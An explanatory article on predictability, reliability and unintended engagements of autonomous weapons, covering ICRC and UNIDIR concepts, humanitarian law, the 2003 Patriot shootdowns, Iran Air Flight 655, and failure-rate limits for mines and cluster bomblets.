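# Predictability and reliability requirements for autonomous weapons, and the problem of unintended engagements

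## What "predictable", "reliable" and "unintended engagement" mean

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and the US government and the chair of the UN talks in Geneva use close variants of this definition. The definition depends on what the weapon does after activation, so it covers some old and simple devices as well as new ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), includes mines, rapid-fire guns that defend ships against missiles, systems that protect tanks in the same way, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something to strike. Phalanx, an American ship-defence gun,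 entered service in 1980.

All of these weapons work in roughly the same way. Designers or operators give the weapon a target profile, which is a general description of what to attack, such as a type of radar signal, a heat signature, a shape, a speed or a weight. When a sensor reading matches the profile, the weapon applies force. The person who switched it on chose the kind of target and had some say over where and for how long it would operate, but did not choose the particular object and usually will not know which one the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

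A commander has to judge the effects of an autonomous weapon before activating it, because activation is the last moment at which a person is certain to exercise judgement, whereas a soldier with a rifle can look again before firing. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess every strike the weapon could make, whatever might trigger it, over the whole area and time it is active, and must allow for foreseeable changes during that time. They can only do that if the number of possible outcomes is small. Armed forces have mostly kept it small by using such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians, and with an operator supervising who can stop them. According to the ICRC, these limits are loosening as militaries add artificial intelligence (AI) and widen the range of targets.

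### Reliability, predictability and understandability

Reliability is how consistently a system performs as designed, without failure, under stated conditions. Engineers can often measure it by operating the weapon many times and counting malfunctions, but the result applies only to the conditions tested. A fuse that works 99 times in 100 on a dry test range may do worse in mud, and engineers can't work out its success rate there from the dry-range result. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, criticises opponents of these weapons for treating reliability as a simple measure, when context and the user's own part in the result both affect it.

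Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do and what effects it will have in a given setting. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes a narrow sense, knowing the process by which the system carries out its task, from a broad sense, knowing the outcome of activating it in particular circumstances.

A landmine may detonate every time something above a set weight presses on it, which makes it highly reliable and, in the narrow sense, highly predictable. But the soldier who buries it cannot say whether an enemy scout or a farmer will step on it, or in which year. The ICRC makes the same point about loitering weapons that home in on radar. Such a weapon may find and strike the right type of radar every time, but its user does not know which radar it will strike or whether there are civilians beside it.

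An ordinary bomb with a known dud rate of 5% is less reliable than the mine. But if an air force drops 1,000 of them on a chosen target and each one fails independently, it should expect 50 duds, with about a 95% chance that the number will lie between 36 and 64. Planners can carry extra bombs and tell clearance teams roughly how much unexploded ordnance to look for. They do not know which bombs will fail, but they know where and when the bombs will land, which is most of what they need to judge the effects.

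The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but shared software can make them happen together. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation, warns that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time across a whole force. A 5% failure rate could then mean that all 1,000 weapons work on nineteen days and all fail on the twentieth. The average is the same, but planners can no longer treat failures as a small, steady loss.

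The other distinction that recurs in this debate comes from *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The report separates technical predictability, which concerns how the machine performs, from operational predictability, which concerns what happens when somebody uses it in a given environment. These resemble the ICRC's narrow and broad senses, although technical predictability emphasises performance, while the ICRC's narrow sense emphasises knowledge of the process. Better engineering can raise technical predictability, but operational predictability also depends on the terrain, the enemy, the people living nearby and how long the weapon stays active.

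Commanders can therefore improve operational predictability without changing the software, by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates. A weapon active for an hour over empty sea has fewer possible outcomes than one active for a day over a populated coast. The ICRC (2019) told a UN meeting in Geneva that the risk of unlawful strikes grows with the variability of the environment and with the time between activation and the use of force. It added that such limits would suffice only in the narrowest circumstances, because most battlefields are hard to predict.

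Nobody can certify a weapon as predictable once and for all. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) describes predictability and understandability as neither static nor universally measurable, since they vary with the operator's capacity to understand the system and with the surroundings. The same drone may be predictable to the engineers who built it and much less so to a conscript with two weeks' training. Any rule that demands "sufficient" predictability therefore has to specify which operators and environments it means.

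Machine learning makes a system's behaviour still harder to predict. Instead of writing rules for recognising a target, developers train a statistical model on large numbers of examples, and its behaviour depends on internal values that even its operators cannot fully interpret. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) noted that engineers could not then produce formal proofs of how such systems would behave. They could only test them in a range of scenarios and observe the results, which gives weaker assurance. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, argued that learning can make a system more accurate at certain tasks while making its overall performance harder to foresee. Commanders may therefore have good reason to prefer a model that misidentifies three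 vehicles in a hundred, always ones under camouflage nets, to a model that misidentifies only one in a hundred but whose error nobody can predict.

Knowing that, though, requires understandability, which UN texts call "explainability". This is how well the people responsible can understand why and how a system behaves as it does. Holland Michel's study starts from the idea that AI should do what people expect, and for reasons they can understand. A system can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, an image classifier may give consistent results over thousands of test pictures even though its developers can't say which features of a picture produce them. Conversely, people can fully understand how a landmine works without knowing who its victim will be.

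Understanding matters mainly for conditions that nobody has tested. The ICRC pointed out in 2019 that testers cannot try every input that an environment might supply. Knowing why a system succeeded in trials gives them some basis for saying whether it will succeed elsewhere. Otherwise they can only extrapolate from the trial results. The British advocacy group Article 36 says that without sufficient understanding of a system, people lose predictability too. A related term, traceability, is the ability to reconstruct the data, design choices and processing behind a system's output after the event. Investigators need this to find out why a weapon struck a particular person or object.

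UNIDIR's 2016 paper notes that a commander would not want friendly weapons to be so predictable that the enemy could counter them more easily. A weapon can in principle be transparent to its users and obscure to everyone else. But secrecy can limit who gets to examine the system, and a commander who wants radio silence for the sake of surprise may give up the link an operator would have used to watch the weapon and stop it.

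### Unintended engagements and their causes

An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what was lawful and intended. The US directive on autonomy in weapons defines the term similarly. Not every failure is an unintended engagement, since a missile can fail by falling harmlessly into the sea. The term also excludes some civilian harm, because an attacker may foresee some harm to civilians near a military target and lawfully accept it.

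The term is also wider than "failure", at least as a test engineer would use that word, since a landmine that kills a farmer has worked as designed. UNIDIR's 2016 paper avoids this difficulty by using a broad American definition, under which a system fails if it does not perform as intended *or* as designed. That definition expressly includes unanticipated battlefield situations, which a reliability figure based on counting malfunctions leaves out.

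Experts whom UNIDIR convened in April 2016 drew up a long catalogue of things that can go wrong. Most of them fit under six headings:

- Component failure: a sensor, a fuse or a piece of code does not work as its designers meant it to.
- Misclassification: the software matches a civilian or friendly object to the profile of an enemy target.
- Correct function in an unforeseen setting: the weapon does what its designers specified, in circumstances they had not considered.
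- Human error with the machine: an operator misreads a display, enters the wrong settings or accepts a wrong output.
- Enemy interference: an opponent jams a link, feeds the sensors false signals ("spoofing"), sets out decoys or hacks the software.
- Interaction with other systems: automated systems respond to one another in ways that none of their designers planned.

One incident can easily have several of these causes. For example, an enemy decoy may cause a misclassification, which a tired operator then approves. Distinguishing the causes is useful because their remedies differ. Sturdier parts and quality control address the first cause but not the third, which calls for restricting where and when people use the weapon.

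Misclassification is the cause of unintended engagements that people most readily associate with AI, and its danger depends largely on whether anyone has seen the error before. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* explains that soldiers can watch for a targeting camera's mistakes if trials show that it sometimes takes trees for civilians. But if an infrared sensor registers a cluster of hot radiators as a group of people, and this never happened in trials, soldiers have no reason to doubt it until after the attack. Such unforeseen errors often come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it encounters in use. Spazian and colleagues also list other data problems, such as incomplete, low-quality or false data.

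Holland Michel calls the resulting failures "known unknowns". In a UNIDIR announcement, he described the failure modes of autonomous systems as "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong if it means that users can foresee nothing. They can know that a camera system will struggle in fog, or that a landscape missing from the training data will cause trouble, but they often cannot foresee the specific error or when it will happen. Spazian and colleagues point out that it may therefore be impossible to blame anyone for a particular fault that nobody could have anticipated, even though everybody knew the system would fail somehow.

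Two of the other causes, enemy interference and human error, also limit what test results can show. The ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict because hacking, spoofing and deception are part of war and largely absent from peacetime. A trial can include a mock enemy, but it can use only the tricks its own side has thought of. Having a person check the machine is the obvious safeguard, but people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This tendency, called automation bias, has contributed to accidents in aviation and medicine. It tends to grow as the machine improves, since a long run of correct outputs gives the operator little reason to look closely at the next one.

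UNIDIR's 2016 paper sets out both sides of an old dispute over whether careful organisations can prevent serious accidents with hazardous technology. High reliability theory holds that extremely safe operation is possible with good design, constant training and a culture that dwells on what might go wrong. Its usual examples are aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that a fault in one part affects the next with no slack in between. Even backup systems can cause accidents, according to this theory, because they add parts that may interact unexpectedly. The paper leans towards the second theory for autonomous weapons, because organisations with good safety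 records depend on attentive people who catch small errors early, and an autonomous weapon operates largely without them.

### The legal rules

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the main ones as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the treaty. None of the rules mentions autonomous weapons, but several depend on an attacker being able to foresee the effects of an attack.

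The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. It also protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Following the rule is difficult with an autonomous weapon because a target's status can change between activation and strike. An incoming missile will still be a lawful target ten minutes later, but by then a lorry may have passed to civilians and a soldier may be surrendering.

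Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander who cannot estimate what a weapon will hit, or what will be near the target, cannot compare them.

The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, to verify that the target is a military objective. If it later turns out that the target is not a lawful one, or that civilians would suffer excessive harm, they must call the attack off or suspend it. Lawyers disagree about how these duties apply to autonomous weapons. In the ICRC's view, each attack begins at activation, and people must make these assessments by then because the weapon afterwards acts without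 human intervention. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replies that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack. He argues that the operator cannot fully meet it at activation because nobody can verify a target that has not yet been found.

The disagreement affects how much legality depends on predictability. If the ICRC is right, it depends almost entirely on the commander's forecast, and using a weapon whose possible strikes the commander cannot assess in advance is unlawful. If Sari is right, part of the checking happens later, some of it inside the machine, so legality must also depend on how reliably the machine does it. Sari's reading fits the words of the rule more closely, but it is harder to reconcile with the ICRC's insistence that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

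IHL also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Another rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot aim them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects. Because this second rule concerns a weapon's normal or expected use rather than a particular attack, an attacker can still use a lawful weapon unlawfully, for example by releasing it over a crowded town with a target profile suited to the open sea.

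States are supposed to ask these questions early, during legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers rely on testing and evaluation, the trials and analysis that establish how a system performs, including in realistic conditions. If the software goes on learning after deployment, the weapon in use is no longer quite the one they reviewed. The ICRC argued in 2019 that such a weapon would be unlawful, because the change would also invalidate the user's assessment at activation.

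These general rules contain no figure for how reliable or predictable a weapon must be. In the same 2019 statement, the ICRC acknowledged that it was hard to say exactly what levels the law requires, and asked governments for their views.

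## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot ground-based air-defence system shot down a British Tornado bomber and an American F/A-18 fighter, killing all three airmen aboard. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for part of an enemy missile system and destroyed it, without injuring anyone. Detailed British and American investigations show how crews using a highly automated weapon that had been in service for years came to shoot down friendly aircraft.

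### How Patriot works

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control cabin, where two soldiers watch radar screens. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre. When the radar detects an object, the computer starts a "track", a running record of the object's position, speed and course. It classifies the track by comparing the flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. The soldiers then see a symbol for the type of object, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. They can select the symbol to query the object by radio or to see more data about it.

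*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise a launch, whereas in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode makes Patriot an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense, and leaves the crew to watch the screens, notice any mistake and intervene in time.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, in air that friendly aircraft also use, and Hawley considered its software too "brittle" for that setting, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began using it in combat in the 1991 Gulf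 War, because a ballistic missile attack leaves too little time for people to control each step. The Army came out of that war with great confidence in the mode.

Friendly aircraft identify themselves using Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). A ground station or another aircraft sends a radio signal, and a transponder on the friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists five modes. The two that mattered in Iraq were Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that a target is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder won't reply either. Patriot's software nevertheless treated the lack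 of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on the screen, heading towards them. They sent an IFF signal and received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The Patriot missile hit the aircraft at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

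The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and everything on their screen indicated that they were under attack. The British Board of Inquiry investigated why the screen was misleading and concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the Mode 4 transponder before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The air force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the Tornado's crew did not know they needed to follow it.

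The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The planners who wrote the return procedures had also not taken into account where the Patriot batteries were or the arcs their missiles could cover.

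The software then worked as specified. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the Army should have used much narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

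*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US government news story, reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied, but five of its eight contributory factors concerned how the Army had programmed, equipped or used Patriot. The board's explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because some transponders will always fail and a safe arrangement has to allow for that.

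### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let Patriot stay in automatic mode but prevented it from firing until someone switched a launcher back to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account, in which one Patriot battery mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target, and each report made the operators more confident in the others.

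*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives more detail about the second battery, Echo Battery. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the unit but left before the shootdown, so he relied on unnamed sources for this part. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo Battery's own position. The crew could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone did.

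Hawley explains why the missiles left so soon. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion command centre, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Central Command's summary describes an order to launch, but Riggs's sources, like Hawley, describe an order about readiness. If they are right, nobody at the command centre deliberately decided to attack, and a human step that commanders had added as a safeguard triggered the launch.

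There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile switched on its seeker to find the target and found White's aircraft instead. According to Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, when several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce a false missile track. Ding draws partly on Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called his analysis an informed guess. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had little data with which to check it.

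If the interference theory is correct, the operators were wrong to be reassured by the second battery's report. Two independent radars showing the same missile are much stronger evidence than one, but here the second radar may have helped create the false track, so its report added almost no evidence that the missile was real.

Both types of error had occurred before. Citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, Ding reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that the Army neither corrected the problem nor covered it in training. Before the invasion, Riggs watched soldiers in Kuwait follow what looked like an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to fire. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes,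 a battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

### Rare errors and millions of observations

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied Patriot's performance in Iraq and judged its defence against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Eight of these engagements were certainly successful, and the ninth probably was. But coalition aircraft also made 41,000 flights during the war, and the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries. The task force pointed out that this created millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could lead to a shootdown.

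The expected number of errors is the number of opportunities multiplied by the chance of error at each one:

E = N × p

With a million observations and a one-in-a-million chance of error, E is 1. If each of the 60 batteries had observed each of the 41,000 flights once, N would be 2.46 million. That is only a rough guide, because no battery could see every flight and many batteries would have observed the same flight repeatedly. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−E), which gives the following results for 2.46 million observations:

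| Chance of error per observation | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 50 million | 0.05 | 5% |

A test programme could not realistically confirm rates this low. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million independent observations without an error. The observations in Iraq were not independent. The Tornado's failed transponder would not have replied to any battery that interrogated it, so errors of that kind come in clusters.

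The same record looks much worse when errors are counted per target engaged. Patriot crews engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of their targets were friendly, even though the error rate per observation may have been below one in a million. An engineer would naturally quote the rate per observation, but the share of friendly targets is a better guide to how far a crew should trust the system when it proposes a target. Crews should have trusted it even less if Riggs is right that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war. With 300 false tracks and nine real missiles, for example, only about 3% of missile symbols would have been genuine. The same problem affects any classifier that searches for rare targets among many harmless objects, including those that use machine learning.

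The task force identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and crews were trained to trust it. This approach suited a heavy missile attack better than the conditions in 2003, when there were nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights in a month.

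The task force recommended better IFF, which lowers the chance of error at each observation, and safe return corridors, which reduce the number of opportunities for error by keeping friendly aircraft away from the batteries. It also wanted operators to have more control over major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

### Training crews to doubt the system

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In a 1992 paper on automation in air defence, he had warned that crews would come to rely on Patriot too much. After the war, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

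He argues that the Army gave crews a job that people do badly and then prepared them poorly for it. Monitoring a machine that is almost always right is tiring and dull, and operators with little to do lose track of the situation they may suddenly have to take over. The commanding general at Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air-defence crews, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army had also reduced the crews' experience and training time after 1991, and its board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. A crew that has practised only the standard sequence will struggle with an unusual case for much the same reason as the software does.

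This is automation bias, which Hawley usually calls "automation misuse". These crews trusted the machine because their instructors had told them to, so "misuse" can wrongly suggest a personal failing. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it said he could have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought that judgment relied on hindsight, and Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

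Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference, because even experienced operators would have had very little time or information with which to overrule Patriot's classification. He thinks the main errors came years earlier, when the Army and Raytheon fixed the requirements at the start and left most testing by users until the design was nearly finished, when correcting a flaw was slow and expensive. Hawley makes the same criticism of military procurement, so the two differ mainly in emphasis.

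Events on the night of 2 April support Hawley on one point. About 100 miles south of Echo Battery, the crew of Alpha Battery saw the other F/A-18's symbol change to a missile on their screen. They had orders to launch, but they also had more time. According to Riggs's sources, the officers examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

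After the war, the commander of the British air force's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure in the Tornado, and a test of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The US Army added checks to the sequence of decisions before a launch and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. But he wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer, that personnel rules still moved soldiers on before they became expert, and that similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. Defense News' *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (2018) reported that Raytheon was preparing the first new look for the operators' screens in decades.

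### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, displays and missile control. Patriot's software gave crews in Kuwait and Iraq false classifications in 2003, whereas Aegis collected accurate data on the airliner, much of which the sailors misread or ignored.

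The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the flight's final minutes from the data tapes of the *Vincennes*. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used, and was climbing normally within its assigned air corridor. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had received intelligence warnings of a possible attack that weekend.

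The first mistake was in identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner transmitted a civilian code throughout its flight, but the operator responsible for identification read a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. To interrogate a moving aircraft, he had to adjust the range setting by hand to follow it. He left the setting near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, and the military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there.

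A sailor in the control room then began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. When the first missile left the launcher, the system's data showed the aircraft at 12,950 feet and still climbing, at 385 knots. The ship's crew later told headquarters that it had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The captain, Will Rogers, had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner's crew had not answered the ship's radio warnings.

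Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led the crew into "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. Ding notes that later researchers instead blamed information overload and poor displays. An engineer who had worked on Aegis told Ding that he had pushed unsuccessfully for an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to calculate this themselves from successive altitude readings during combat. Aegis may also have automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. A sailor who asked for data on the old number would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

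The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire. General George Crist of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's combat system alone. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, which was not in the gunfight, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

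### Does a human in the loop prevent unintended engagements?

People often propose a "human in the loop", someone who must approve each attack, as the remedy for errors by automated weapons. The *Vincennes* had one, and so did the battery that shot down the Tornado. Human approval therefore does not rule out unintended engagements, because a person can deliberately fire at a target they have misidentified. Its value depends on how many errors the person prevents and how many they add.

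Suppose that software misclassifies a share p of N friendly flights, that the crew fail to catch a share m of those errors, and that they wrongly attack a share h of the flights the software classified correctly. The expected number of friendly aircraft attacked is then:

N × [p × m + (1 − p) × h]

If a system misclassified one in 1,000 of 41,000 flights, a rate chosen purely for illustration, a crew that approved every engagement would attack 41 friendly aircraft. A crew that caught 95% of the errors would attack about two. If that crew also misread one correctly classified flight in 20,000, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did with the airliner, it would attack about two more. The human check would still be well worth having in this example, because it would cut the number of friendly aircraft attacked from 41 to about four. With a much more accurate machine, the crew's own mistakes could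 outnumber the ones it prevented.

How many errors a crew catches depends largely on whether it has information that the machine did not use and enough time to consult it. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no view of the wider airspace and no more than a minute to act, so its soldiers could do little except repeat the software's judgement. Alpha Battery's officers had time to look at the target's flight data. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode. He writes that American rules had required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot for about 20 years, but that in practice officials were satisfied if somebody was sitting at the controls.

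These accidents probably make human checks look less effective than they are, because investigators study cases where a check failed. If hundreds of false tracks appeared in 2003 and only two friendly aircraft were lost, crews and commanders may have stopped many other mistaken launches, although some of the tracks may never have met the conditions for firing. Nobody published a count of the launches that people prevented, so we can't calculate how effective the checks were.

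Human mistakes of this kind have continued despite better equipment. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* misidentified an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier over the Red Sea and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a missile also missed a second F/A-18 by about 100 feet.

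Closer human control can also weaken missile defence. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews fired no more missiles in that war and shot down no more friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile would often have arrived before they got permission to fire. Hawley thinks the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that the coalition was lucky that no more missiles came. Failing to stop a missile can kill more people than a mistaken launch. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software prevented a battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Hawley therefore still supports automatic operation against mass missile attacks, when operators would be overwhelmed if they insisted on checking every target.

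## Failure-rate limits for mines and cluster munitions

Governments have set numerical limits on weapon failures since 1996, first for landmines and later for cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives called submunitions or bomblets. A mine or an unexploded bomblet can kill someone years after the fighting, so negotiators and defence ministries tried to limit the share that stays live. Unexploded bomblets are much easier to count than the mistaken identifications made with Patriot or Aegis, but the limits still proved hard to verify and meet.

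### The 1996 limits on mines

The limits for mines are in *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. They cover anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance, and hand-laid mines outside areas that soldiers have fenced, marked and kept under watch. Each mine must have a mechanism that destroys it automatically and a back-up that permanently disables it when a component such as the battery runs out. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

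An army that scatters 1,000 such mines may therefore leave up to 100 intact after a month, but only one that still works after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up has to disable 99 of every 100 mines that the first fails to destroy, because 10% × 1% is one in 1,000. This calculation does not hold if one fault can stop both mechanisms.

These two figures limit how long a mine stays dangerous but not whom it injures during that time, so a mine that kills a farmer on its third day still complies with both.

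The protocol requires states to design and construct mines to meet the figures, but does not specify a test, sample size or confidence level. Governments report each year on the steps they have taken and consult one another about problems. The same annex requires every anti-personnel mine to give a detector a signal equivalent to eight grams of iron. Anyone with a detector can check that on a single mine, whereas checking a rate of one in 1,000 takes thousands of mines and four months.

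States could also postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced, and the Dutch government's treaty database records a declaration by Belarus under this clause in 2004. The negotiators agreed on no figure for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need an "effective" self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

### The M85 bomblet in tests and in Lebanon

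In February 2007 Norway launched the Oslo Process, negotiations on a treaty against cluster munitions that cause unacceptable harm to civilians. Some governments wanted to exempt weapons whose bomblets had a self-destruct mechanism or failed less than 1% of the time. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet that many experts considered the most reliable of its kind. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared the bomblet's test results with the unexploded M85s left in Lebanon. King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for the mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid.

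An artillery shell carries 49 M85 bomblets and releases them a few hundred metres above the ground. The spin of the shell moves a slide in each bomblet's fuse into the armed position, while a trailing ribbon unscrews the firing pin. When the bomblet lands, the pin should strike the detonator. If that fails, a slow-burning charge should fire the same detonator 15 seconds after arming.

British commanders who used M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. They fired 102,802 of them, which at that rate would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total, but nobody kept systematic records.

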